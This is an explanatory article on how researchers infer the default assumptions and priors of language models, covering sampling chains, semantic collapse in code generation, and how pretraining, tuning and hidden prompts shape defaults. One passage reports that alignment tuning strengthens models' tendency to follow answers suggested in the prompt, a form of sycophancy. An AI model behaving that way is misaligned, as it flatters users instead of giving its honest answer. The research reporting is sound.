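A result that Griffiths and Michael Kalish published in 2007 justifies this method. Here h is the lifespan and d is the man's age. A Bayesian who answers by sampling draws h from the posterior, p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) p(h). The researcher then draws a new d from p(d|h), which here is 1/h for every age up to h. If the predictions across a large number of chains already follow the prior, p(h), then drawing an age for each chain produces pairs of h and d with the joint distribution p(d|h) p(h). Replacing each h with a fresh draw from p(h|d) leaves that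 joint distribution unchanged, because p(h|d) is the distribution of h among pairs with the same d. The new predictions therefore also follow p(h). Under mild conditions, chains that start from other predictions approach the same distribution. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

Suppose, for example, that a model's prior allows only two lifespans, 40 with probability 20% and 80 with probability 80%. If the man is over 40, the answer must be 80. If he is 40 or younger, the posterior weights are proportional to 0.2/40 and 0.8/80, which gives a probability of 1/3 for 40 and 2/3 for 80. A chain at 40 always draws an age of 40 or less, so it returns to 40 with probability 1/3. A chain at 80 draws such an age half the time, so it moves to 40 with probability 1/6. The share of chains at 40 therefore approaches the prior's 20% from either starting point. It falls to 33%, 22%, 20.4%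 and 20.1% over four rounds if every chain starts at 40, and rises to 17%, 19% and 19.9% over three rounds if every chain starts at 80.

This method requires the model to sample its answer from its posterior. A model that always gave the more probable lifespan would answer 80 every time, and the prior for 80 estimated from the chains would be 100%.

The researcher must also draw the new data the way the model assumes they arise. The lifespan question leaves some doubt about this, because a model could read "a random 31-year-old man" as someone picked from all living 31-year-olds, as an actuary would. The posterior weights in the example would then be 0.2 and 0.8 for any age up to 40, without the division by lifespan, and the chains would settle with 11% of samples at 40 instead of 20%. The error for GPT-4 would be smaller, because most real lifespans are closer together than 40 and 80.

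*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same convergence result to training a model on its own output. Each generation of training acts as one round, and the model's biases grow. In the GPT-4 chains, by contrast, only the prompt changed between rounds.

### What the chains found in GPT-4

For everyday quantities, such as lifespans, film lengths and baking times for cakes, the peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched those from earlier chains with human participants. Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. They estimated that the lifespan chains converged after two rounds, while the film-earnings chains took 11 of the 12 rounds. The clearest difference was for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, where GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. People overestimate these reigns, probably because they apply modern lifespans to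 ancient Egypt.

Zhu and Griffiths tested the recovered prior more strictly on a causal problem, where it predicted GPT-4's answers only a little better than a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely. They told GPT-4 how many of 16 DNA fragments had an active gene with and without a certain protein, and asked it to estimate the protein's effect. They then used the prior recovered after 12 rounds to predict a separate set of GPT-4's judgements. When the protein turned genes on, the typical error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for the flat prior. When the protein turned genes off, the flat prior had the slightly smaller error, 0.26 against 0.27, although the recovered prior's predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers.

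A chain can also produce an estimate when direct questions don't. Asked directly when people would colonise Mars, GPT-4 mostly responded with apologies and wide ranges. Zhu and Griffiths instead asked when people might colonise Mars if they colonised the Moon by a given year. They drew the next Moon year at random between 2024 and GPT-4's last answer. The median answer was 2050. Similar chains gave medians of 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2042 for superhuman AI. These figures depend on the rule for drawing years, which the researchers chose to minimise their assumptions. No evidence shows that GPT-4 related the two dates in that way, so the medians are less secure than the lifespan results.

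In the coin experiment, GPT-4 was given the number of heads in 10 flips and predicted the number in 100 flips of the same coin. The researchers used the predicted share of heads to simulate 10 new flips, then repeated the cycle to form a chain. The chains began with shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. By the twelfth round, most were close to all heads or all tails, giving a U-shaped distribution. Taken as GPT-4's prior, this distribution puts nearly all its probability on completely biased coins. Zhu and Griffiths noted that chains of human predictions have the same shape.

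### How a chain can produce a false prior

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for the coin results. The model may only repeat the proportion it has just seen, without using a prior, so that after 3 heads in 10 flips it predicts 30 in 100. If one round has X heads, the number in the next round would then have a binomial distribution with 10 flips and a probability of heads of X/10.

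A chain that reaches 10 heads stays there, because the model then predicts 100 heads in 100 flips and every later flip is a head. The same happens with tails after a round with no heads. From any other result, each round has some chance of coming up all heads or all tails. After 3 heads, for example, the chance of 10 tails in the next round is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The combined chance of all heads or all tails is smallest after 5 heads but never zero, so every chain eventually ends in one or the other.

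The starting value determines what share of the chains ends at all heads and what share at all tails. If the current round has X heads out of 10, the expected number in the next round is 10 × X/10 = X, so the average over many chains never changes. Suppose the chains start at 3 heads and a share p of them ends at all heads. The final average is then 10p, which must still equal 3, so p = 0.3 and the other 70% of the chains end at all tails. If they had started at 8 heads, 80% would have ended at all heads and 20% at all tails. The model used no prior, so the apparent "prior" comes from the researcher's choice of starting value.

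Twelve rounds are enough for the U shape to appear. In each round, the product of the shares of heads and tails, averaged over the chains, falls by a tenth, so after 12 rounds it is 28% of its starting value. A model that exaggerates the imbalance between heads and tails would produce the U shape in fewer rounds. *BayesBench* (2026), which gave models up to 100 flips of a biased coin, found that larger models' predictions often moved towards 0 or 1 while the correct Bayesian answer was still far from either.

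An ordinary convergence test can fail to detect that a distribution is still changing. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the coin chains converged after a single round, yet they describe the distribution as shifting gradually towards the ends. For the causal chains they used a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they used it for the coins too, it would not have detected chains moving from the middle towards both ends in equal numbers.

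### Checking whether the answers are draws

Cui and Yu propose running the chains from different starting values and comparing where they end. True Gibbs sampling reaches the same distribution from any reasonable start, whereas a model that repeats proportions does not. They tried this on six models at temperature 1, starting the coin chains at every number of heads from 0 to 10.

| Model | Result of the coin chains |
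|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | The share ending at all heads rose in line with the starting value, as the derivation predicts |
| GPT-4o | Nearly all chains ended at all heads, whatever the start |
| Gemma 2 2B | The reverse of GPT-4o, with chains avoiding all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | A bell shape centred on half heads, whatever the start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low shares of heads, whatever the start |

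GPT-4o mini fails the test, so its U shape is not evidence of a prior. GPT-4o's result did not depend on the starting point, but Cui and Yu do not believe its prior is that every coin lands heads. They found that it avoided predicting zero heads, which keeps chains from getting stuck there. Even a small departure from repeating the observed proportion could produce this result. Suppose a model predicts 1 head in 100 after seeing none in 10. A chain at zero heads then has about a 10% chance each round of producing a head and moving away. A chain at all heads can never leave, so given enough rounds, every chain ends there.

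A model's chains can end in the same distribution from every start even if the model doesn't sample from its posterior, though Cui and Yu treat the two Claude models and Llama as samplers on that basis. For example, a model with a flat prior could always report the average of its posterior, which is (X + 1)/12 after X heads in 10 flips. Its chains would also approach one distribution from any start. That distribution is a hump centred on one half with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the prior is flat with a standard deviation of 0.29. The Claude models' bell shapes could therefore come from a prior centred on fair coins or from a model that reports averages from a flat prior.

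The lifespan task has the same difficulty. All six models reached similar distributions from different starts, and Cui and Yu again concluded that they were sampling. But a model would also pass if it followed a fixed rule, such as answering 80 for every man up to 75 and adding five years for anyone older. Once its chains settled, over nine in ten predictions would be 80, and the small spread around that figure would come from the random ages. Varying the start is therefore better at exposing a false prior than at confirming a true one. Even a failed test is informative only if the chains run for enough rounds, since a model that really did expect completely biased coins would very rarely move away from all heads. Cui and Yu tested two tasks and did not rerun the original GPT-4, so they have shown that its coin result has another possible cause, but not which cause is right.

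A quicker check is to repeat the question with the same data. After 3 heads in 10, a model that samples from its posterior should give widely varying answers, with a standard deviation of 13 heads in 100 under a flat prior and 14 under a strongly U-shaped one. If the model answers "30" nearly every time, it is not sampling, and its chain cannot recover a prior because the chain needs random draws. This isn't necessarily a mistake by the model, since a sensible forecaster asked for a prediction would give the same best estimate each time.

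Even when a model's answers vary, they may not follow Bayes' rule. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo on medical data by instructing it to predict outcomes as a linear model would. They fitted linear models to its predictions, recovering a prior from those made without example patients in the prompt and a posterior from those made with them. They then checked whether updating the prior on the examples by Bayes' rule gave the same posterior. It did for diabetes data but not for heart disease data. On two other datasets, the predictions made with examples fit a linear model too poorly for a fair test.

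Capstick and colleagues also asked the model to state its prior directly, as a mean and a standard deviation for each medical feature. The stated priors differed from the ones behind the predictions on all five clinical datasets, by 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference). Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions left out knowledge that it could state when asked. GPT-4o showed a similar gap between its descriptions of survey answers and its simulations of respondents. The prior behind a model's predictions matters more than its stated prior to someone who needs to know how the model will behave.

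A chain can converge even if the model has no single coherent prior. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) describe chains in which a model repeatedly fills in one feature of an object given the others, such as a cat's coat given its age and breed. The model's guesses about coats given breeds may contradict its guesses about breeds given coats. The chain still converges to exactly one distribution, a compromise between the conflicting guesses, as long as every value has some chance of appearing.

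Choi and colleagues nevertheless find such chains useful. When they asked the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, separate answers were far from uniform, but a chain that redrew one of 16 numbers at a time came much closer to uniform. With the post-trained version, some of the bias remained in the chain.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Griffiths has since worked on a method that needs no chain. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, give a model many prompts with the same list of possible answers and record the probability of each answer. They work with the logarithms of the ratios between these probabilities and model them as

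y = u + δ + noise

Here u is the preference that all the prompts share, and δ is the effect of any evidence in a particular prompt. If the prompts contain no evidence, δ is zero, and the estimate of u is close to the average of the recorded values. For the leave question, suppose one neutral wording makes the United States three times as probable as the United Kingdom, and another makes it twelve times as probable. Averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of six to one.

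The first test of repeated sampling used random strings of letters, presented as messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. A random string gives no reason to prefer any of the 26 possible shifts, yet all three small models tested clearly favoured some over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher moves letters by three.

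They then used questions about people that the text does not settle. The model could choose an answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, or "unknown". Under the usual method, Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but the recovered distributions showed that the usual score had combined two different faults. The model seldom chose "unknown" for disability, whereas for religion it usually did but leaned towards the stereotype in the remaining cases.

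Cheng and colleagues use the equation to summarise the model's behaviour, without assuming that the model is Bayesian. Their method suits an auditor who can see token probabilities and has a short list of settings. However, both of their experiments relied on prompts that give no evidence about the setting, and the jurisdiction audit showed that such prompts are hard to write.

A single probability can also be consistent with different assumptions. Gupta and colleagues measured the probability of heads in 50 wordings of a prompt about a coin flip, and every model favoured heads. The models without post-training mostly gave heads a probability between 60% and 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. A figure of 70% could mean that the model assumes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, or that it assigns a 70% chance to a coin that always lands heads and a 30% chance to one that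 never does. *BayesBench* notes that one prediction gives the average of a distribution but cannot be used to recover its shape.

### Grouping answers by what they mean

Semantic clustering requires less of a model than the chains do. The researcher collects several answers to the same prompt and counts the different interpretations among them. The method works well for computer programs because running them shows whether two answers do the same thing, even if their code looks different. Software researchers have used disagreement between generated programs as a sign that a task description is underspecified.

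Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show how often the sign is missing. One of their examples asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of either kind. The tests for the task expect the largest whole number, which the description never mentions. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, meaning that repeated samples all adopt one interpretation of a task that allows several. Their algorithm detects it as follows:

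1. Ask the model for a program and keep it as the representative of the first group.
2. Ask for another program and run both on the same set of test inputs.
3. If the outputs match on every input, put the new program in the first group and return to step 2.
4. If any output differs, start a second group and stop, because the model has produced more than one interpretation.
5. If k programs in a row fall into one group, record a collapse.

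They ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.8. The Python tasks were MBPP's 378 beginners' exercises, HumanEval's 164 short functions, and 182 LiveCodeBench competition problems published since the start of 2025. They compared the original descriptions with deliberately underspecified ones. MBPP had three underspecified versions, one ambiguous, one incomplete and one contradictory.

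On average, the underspecified descriptions produced more disagreement than the originals, 2.79 times as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But many underspecified tasks yielded only one interpretation across ten samples. Depending on the model and the version, this happened for 50.3% to 73.0% of MBPP tasks, 76.2% to 89.6% of HumanEval tasks, and 44.5% to 53.3% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

Collapse does harm only if the model settles on an interpretation other than the intended one. On the underspecified MBPP tasks, the models did so in 23% to 55% of all cases, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions. The results for GPT-4.1-mini show that ten matching programs are weak evidence that the model chose the intended interpretation. The last column is the third divided by the second.

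| Underspecified tasks | All ten programs matched | All ten matched and were wrong | Share of matching sets that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

"Wrong" here means that the program failed the tests for the original task, so a program can be a reasonable reading of the altered description and still count as wrong. The contradictory tasks are an extreme case, since no program can satisfy every part of the description. Results were better on HumanEval partly because its descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which replace some of the missing information. On LiveCodeBench, the underspecified descriptions hardly changed the rate of wrong collapse. Many of those failures probably happened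 because the problems were too hard for the model, not because it chose a bad default.

The results also depend on the test inputs. Richter and Papadakis used the official inputs for their main results, but a new task has none. When they used 1,000 generated inputs per task instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of wrong collapse rose by up to 14% on most of the collections, because the generated inputs missed some differences between programs. The rate fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

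The problem also occurs in database searches, which Saparina and Lapata (2025) tested in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. In a request for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, for example, the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Qwen3 4B, a small model, did not cover all the valid readings of any ambiguous request, whether it gave one, five or ten separate answers. In a second test, with ambiguous questions about a passage of text, ten answers covered every reading for 18.7% of questions, compared with 10.6% for one answer.

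Saparina and Latapa also asked the model to list the possible readings of the database requests in one reply. It listed all of them for only 3.8% of requests, and for 74.1% after they trained it to do so. Bad luck in sampling therefore doesn't fully explain the missing readings. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) suggests a possible cause, reporting that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder for models to learn. Richter and Papadakis regard the causes of collapse as an open question.

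### Temperature and sample size

Raising the temperature helps a little. Richter and Papadakis found that increasing it from 0.2 to 1.0 for GPT-4.1-mini reduced the rate of wrong collapse from 15.1% to 10.3% on the original MBPP tasks and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench.

Taking more samples had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0.8, the rate on the original MBPP tasks was 19.6% with five samples, 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. On LiveCodeBench it was 52.2%, 32.4% and 26.4%. Between 23.8% and 61.6% of the underspecified MBPP tasks still had a single interpretation after 25 samples. Models differed greatly. On the ambiguous version, Qwen3-32B's share fell from 73.0% at ten samples to 23.8% at 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 59.8% to 52.6%.

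Other settings of the sampling software can make an interpretation impossible to find. Saparina and Lapata used the developers' recommended settings for Qwen3, which include a top-p of 0.8. With this setting, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 80% and discards the rest. Suppose a single token decides the country in the leave question, with probabilities of 75% for the United States, 15% for the United Kingdom and 10% for India. The first two together reach 90%, so the software discards India. No number of samples would then produce the Indian answer, even though 40% of the users work in India.

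### How much agreement rules out

A short calculation gives the number of samples needed to rule out other interpretations. Suppose that all the alternatives to the one observed have a combined probability of ε in each sample. The chance that k independent samples miss them all is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the number of samples must be at least

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Ruling out alternatives with a combined probability of 1% or more takes log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 samples. Solving the formula for ε instead gives 1 − 0.05^(1/k), the largest combined probability that k matching samples leave open.

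| Matching samples | Combined probability the alternatives could still have |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten matching answers can come from a model that would choose a different interpretation a quarter of the time. If a model assumes the United States in 75% of its answers to the leave question, all ten answers will do so in 5.6% of trials. If a lower temperature raises that share to 95%, all ten will do so in 60% of trials. Small samples are common because large ones are expensive. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of running the 378 MBPP tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about $13 for ten samples per task and over $391 for 300.

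The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, which is false if a provider stores an answer and reuses it. Richter and Papadakis guarded against this by spreading their requests over several sessions and accounts. The limit also applies only to one wording and one set of sampling settings. With the 0.8 cut-off, 299 American answers would show that the software rarely or never returns an Indian answer, but the model could still give India a probability of 10%.

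Repeated sampling can show what the model assumes, P(c|q), but even unlimited samples can't show whether that assumption suits the users. If a model always answers for the United States, its samples will all agree and still be wrong for every employee in India. Agreement is also poor evidence that a prompt is complete, because answers match both when the question is fully specified and when the model has a strong default. A coding assistant that asks for clarification only when its samples disagree will therefore fail to ask on many tasks where it should, as Richter and Papadakis found in simulated dialogues. A better check is to add a country to the question, as Zack and colleagues did with GPT-4, and see whether the answer changes.

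## Tracing an assumption to its source

Repeated sampling may show that an assistant answers the leave question as if the user were in the United States, but it can't show why. The cause determines who can change the default and how. A company can rewrite its chatbot's hidden instructions in minutes, while a default learned in pretraining may survive both new prompts and further tuning. The table lists a test for each of the four most likely sources.

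| Possible source | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Count the settings in an open training corpus and compare the counts with the model's answers | More common settings get more weight, across many questions |
| Post-training | Give the same prompt to the base model (the model straight after pretraining) and to the tuned version | The default is weaker or absent in the base model |
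| Hidden instructions | Ask with and without the product's system prompt | The default disappears without the system prompt |
| Reasoning | Switch the model's reasoning on and off | The default changes |

An assumption can come from several sources at once, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. The tests for hidden instructions and reasoning need no training data, so they are a sensible place to start.

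Calling a model through its developer interface avoids the app's system prompt, although Wang and Suresh warn that the provider may still add instructions. Running an open-weight model locally gives more control, as long as the auditor inspects the full text that reaches the model. Comparing providers is a poor substitute for these methods because providers differ in several ways at once. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different companies use em dashes at very different rates. It attributed this mainly to post-training, but noted that training data and default system prompts also differ between providers.

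The reasoning test works best on one model that can run with or without reasoning, because two separate models also differ in their training. The evidence comes from the final answers over many runs. Justifications in the written reasoning, like DeepSeek-R1's remarks about which patients get a disease, only suggest what to investigate.

### Counting settings in the training text

Most developers keep their training data secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so much of the evidence comes from those models. The search tool infini-gram counts how often a sequence of words appears in a corpus. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used such counts to estimate the probability of each word given the few words before it, then compared these estimates with the probabilities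 from models trained on the same corpus. For the leave question, an auditor could count how often phrases about parental leave appear near each country's name.

Studies from 2022 and 2023, by Razeghi, Kandpal and others, linked how accurately models answer questions to how often the relevant terms appear together in pretraining data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that OLMo was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, across languages and at six points in its training. These results are correlations, and a fact that appears often may also be simpler or follow from other facts in the corpus.

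In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed a model's training documents to test how they affect the facts it learns. They went back to an early saved version of OLMo 2, replaced some of the documents that came next and repeated that stretch of training. They tested the model on facts it had originally learned during that stretch, such as which city is the capital of France. Replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy on these facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. To suppress the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was between 17% and 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

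Their experiment on gender comes closer to testing a default assumption. They gave the model pairs of sentences that mention two professions and include a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun refers to. The model was more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. When the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions, the gap narrowed in both sizes of model they tested. This shows that how the text pairs pronouns with professions is one cause of the bias. Both experiments covered short stretches of early pretraining, and neither varied the amount of text about each country. The claim that models assume the United States because so much text is American remains plausible but untested by this method.

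Closed training data make even a correlation hard to establish. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applied counts from OLMo's corpus to Llama and Qwen models, although nobody outside the companies knows how much those models' training data overlap with that corpus. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers a partial workaround. A statistical model trained to predict term counts from OLMo's internal features worked about as well on GPT-J, an older open model, without using GPT-J's data. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial assistants.

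### When the text misrepresents the world

A model can learn its training text perfectly and still assume the wrong setting, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

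Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how many people in the United States died from 15 causes in 2023 with how often three news outlets mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times its share. The Washington Post and Fox News distributed their coverage similarly, so averaging over outlets with different politics would not remove the bias.

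This skew affects the prior, P(c), in the mixture formula. A model that learned about death only from the Times would give heart disease a weight of 2.8%, when the true figure is 29%. Real training text also includes medical writing, and Our World in Data counted articles rather than model answers, so the figures measure the skew of one source, not of any model.

More text of the same kind would not help. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. Captions rarely state where objects are in relation to each other. Only about 0.1% of those in LAION, a collection of billions of image–text pairs, do so. Models performed poorly on this and other kinds of information that captions omit. Using more data, larger models or translated captions did not solve the problem, but asking annotators specifically for the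 missing information helped. For countries or dates, the equivalent would be to collect text about the neglected settings.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so an auditor can turn the leave question into an unfinished sentence and give the same text to the base model and the tuned version. If the prompts differed, a difference in the answers might come from the wording.

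Such comparisons show that post-training affects some defaults far more than others. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, sway models. Base models other than Qwen almost never followed these cues. Tuning made the internal signal for this behaviour three to five times stronger. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour cultural norms or a person's own preferences. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards personal preferences but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms, so its effect on one model family is a poor guide to its effect on another.

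A stricter test is to tune different base models on the same data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those found in people. Models with the same pretraining had similar biases even after tuning on different instructions, while sharing tuning data had much less effect on how similar their biases were. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave identical post-training to four versions of a model, each trained earlier on text that portrayed AI differently. The versions trained on positive portrayals still behaved better than the baseline after post-training. Because the researchers chose the text, this is causal evidence that pretraining can shape the behaviour of a finished assistant.

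A default that first appears during post-training may also come from pretraining. Many developers tune models using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer and is itself built from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in reward models' values to the base models they were built from. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single words as answers to questions about the "best", "greatest" and "worst". For "best", all ten reward models tended to give higher scores to more common English words, although word frequency should be irrelevant to the question.

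### Why preference tuning favours typical answers

Post-training can also strengthen a default without changing which setting is the favourite. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this effect to the people who rate answers. They propose that raters prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias, and write the reward for an answer y as

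reward = true quality + α log P₀(y|q) + noise

P₀(y|q) is the base model's probability for the answer, a stand-in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, but raters still found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Because the pairs were not matched on other qualities, part of the effect may reflect real advantages of typical text, such as clarity.

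Preference tuning raises the average reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β). Putting the biased reward into this expression gives

P(y|q) ∝ P₀(y|q)^γ × exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, they differ only in the first factor, and any positive α makes γ greater than 1. For the leave question, a rater who doesn't know the user's country may find the American, British and Indian answers equally good. With γ = 2, the American share then rises from 75% to about 95%. Halving the temperature has the same effect, but here the change is built into the model. The HelpSteer estimates can't be used to calculate γ directly, because they use average probabilities per token, while the formula needs the probability of the whole answer.

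Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1 70B. They had the model from each stage continue poems, and scored it higher the more its continuations differed in meaning.

| Stage | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations) | 20.8% |
| After direct preference optimisation (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 10.8% |

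Typicality bias in ratings can explain only the last drop in diversity, and about 70% of the total loss came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. After tuning, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions, repeated answers all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make outputs more or less diverse, depending on the model and the data. An auditor with access to a model's intermediate versions should therefore test each one.

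Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. They reason that the most typical reply to such a request is itself a varied list. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. On the poems, it kept the tuned Tulu model's diversity at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level.

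The method also helps trace a default to its source. When the researchers asked models directly to name a US state, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas. They then asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a probability distribution over the states and compared it with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open corpus. The divergence was only 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match. This suggests that the model had learned a broad distribution that wasn't visible in its single answers. It isn't proof, because RedPajama is a stand-in for Claude's undisclosed training data. A distribution that matches the corpus also reproduces the corpus's reporting bias, so it may still be far from the target distribution π(c).

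### A default that word counts don't explain

Story writing shows how far a model's default can depart from its training text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute to write a story, with no further instructions. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%.

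The name "Elias" made up 2,428 of every million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in published novels and 4.0 in the fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data. The rate in the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data was higher, at 52.7, but still far below the rate in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories that did rose from 3.0% in the supervised data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good outputs.

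Sharpening could turn a small share like this into a dominant one if the remaining probability were split among many alternatives. Suppose one kind of story has a probability of 4% and 960 other kinds have 0.1% each. Sharpening with γ = 2 raises the 4% to 62.5%. Nobody has shown that this happened in OLMo 3. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning instead steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories. They compared word counts and did not retrain the model without the lighthouse stories, so the link they found to the post-training data is correlational.

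### The assumed date

Almost every prompt leaves out the current date. A model's training text ends at a cutoff, and people use the model for months or years afterwards, so even a model that assumes the cutoff date is behind. It may assume an even earlier date, because its training documents come from many different years and the last months before the cutoff are thinly covered, since people go on writing about a year long after it ends. In OLMo 2's main pretraining data, which run to 2023, the most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008.

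Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the assumed year in two ways. The stated year is the one a model gives when asked. The implied year comes from the verb tense the model predicts. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a future year it should predict "will". The implied year is the first year for which the present and future forms have a higher combined probability than the past forms.

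In 13 base models, the implied year differed from the cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years. It was one or two years too early in eight models, correct in four and a year late in one. The implied year also changed with the training data. OLMo 2's pretraining ends with a smaller, curated set of documents, and during that stage the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. Simple counts of years and verb tenses in the same data shifted in the same direction. This is still a correlation, since the new documents differed in more than their dates.

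The stated year has a different source, the fine-tuning data. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, it gave 2023 every time. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the tuning with altered data. The model gave 2021 when they removed every example that contained a year, and 2223 when they added 200 to every year. The implied year mostly did not change, and it matched the new target in only one of eight models tuned on shifted years.

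A date in the system prompt also affects the year a model states more than the year it implies. The researchers told models "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The smaller OLMo 2 stated the right year in about half of cases after ordinary tuning, and in 94.6% after tuning with a year in the system prompt. The year it implied matched the prompt for only six of the 351 years (1.7%). Larger and newer models also scored differently on the two measures.

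| Model | Stated year correct | Implied year correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Asking an assistant for the date is therefore a poor test of the date it assumes in its other answers. Some models, such as Llama 3, receive the current date in a hidden system prompt, so a correct reply may only repeat it. The implied year is also a narrow measure, because a model that uses the wrong tense might still apply the right year's tax rates when told the date. The experiment did not test this.

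### Training on a model's own output

Text written by models can become training data for later models, which can make a default more common. Suppose a developer samples answers to the leave question at a temperature of 0.8, trains the next model on them and repeats the cycle. If each model exactly matches the proportions in its training data, the share of answers that assume an American setting rises from 75% to 82% after one generation, 94% after three and 99% after five. At a temperature of 1, the shares would stay the same on average, but a rare setting could still disappear by chance from a small sample.

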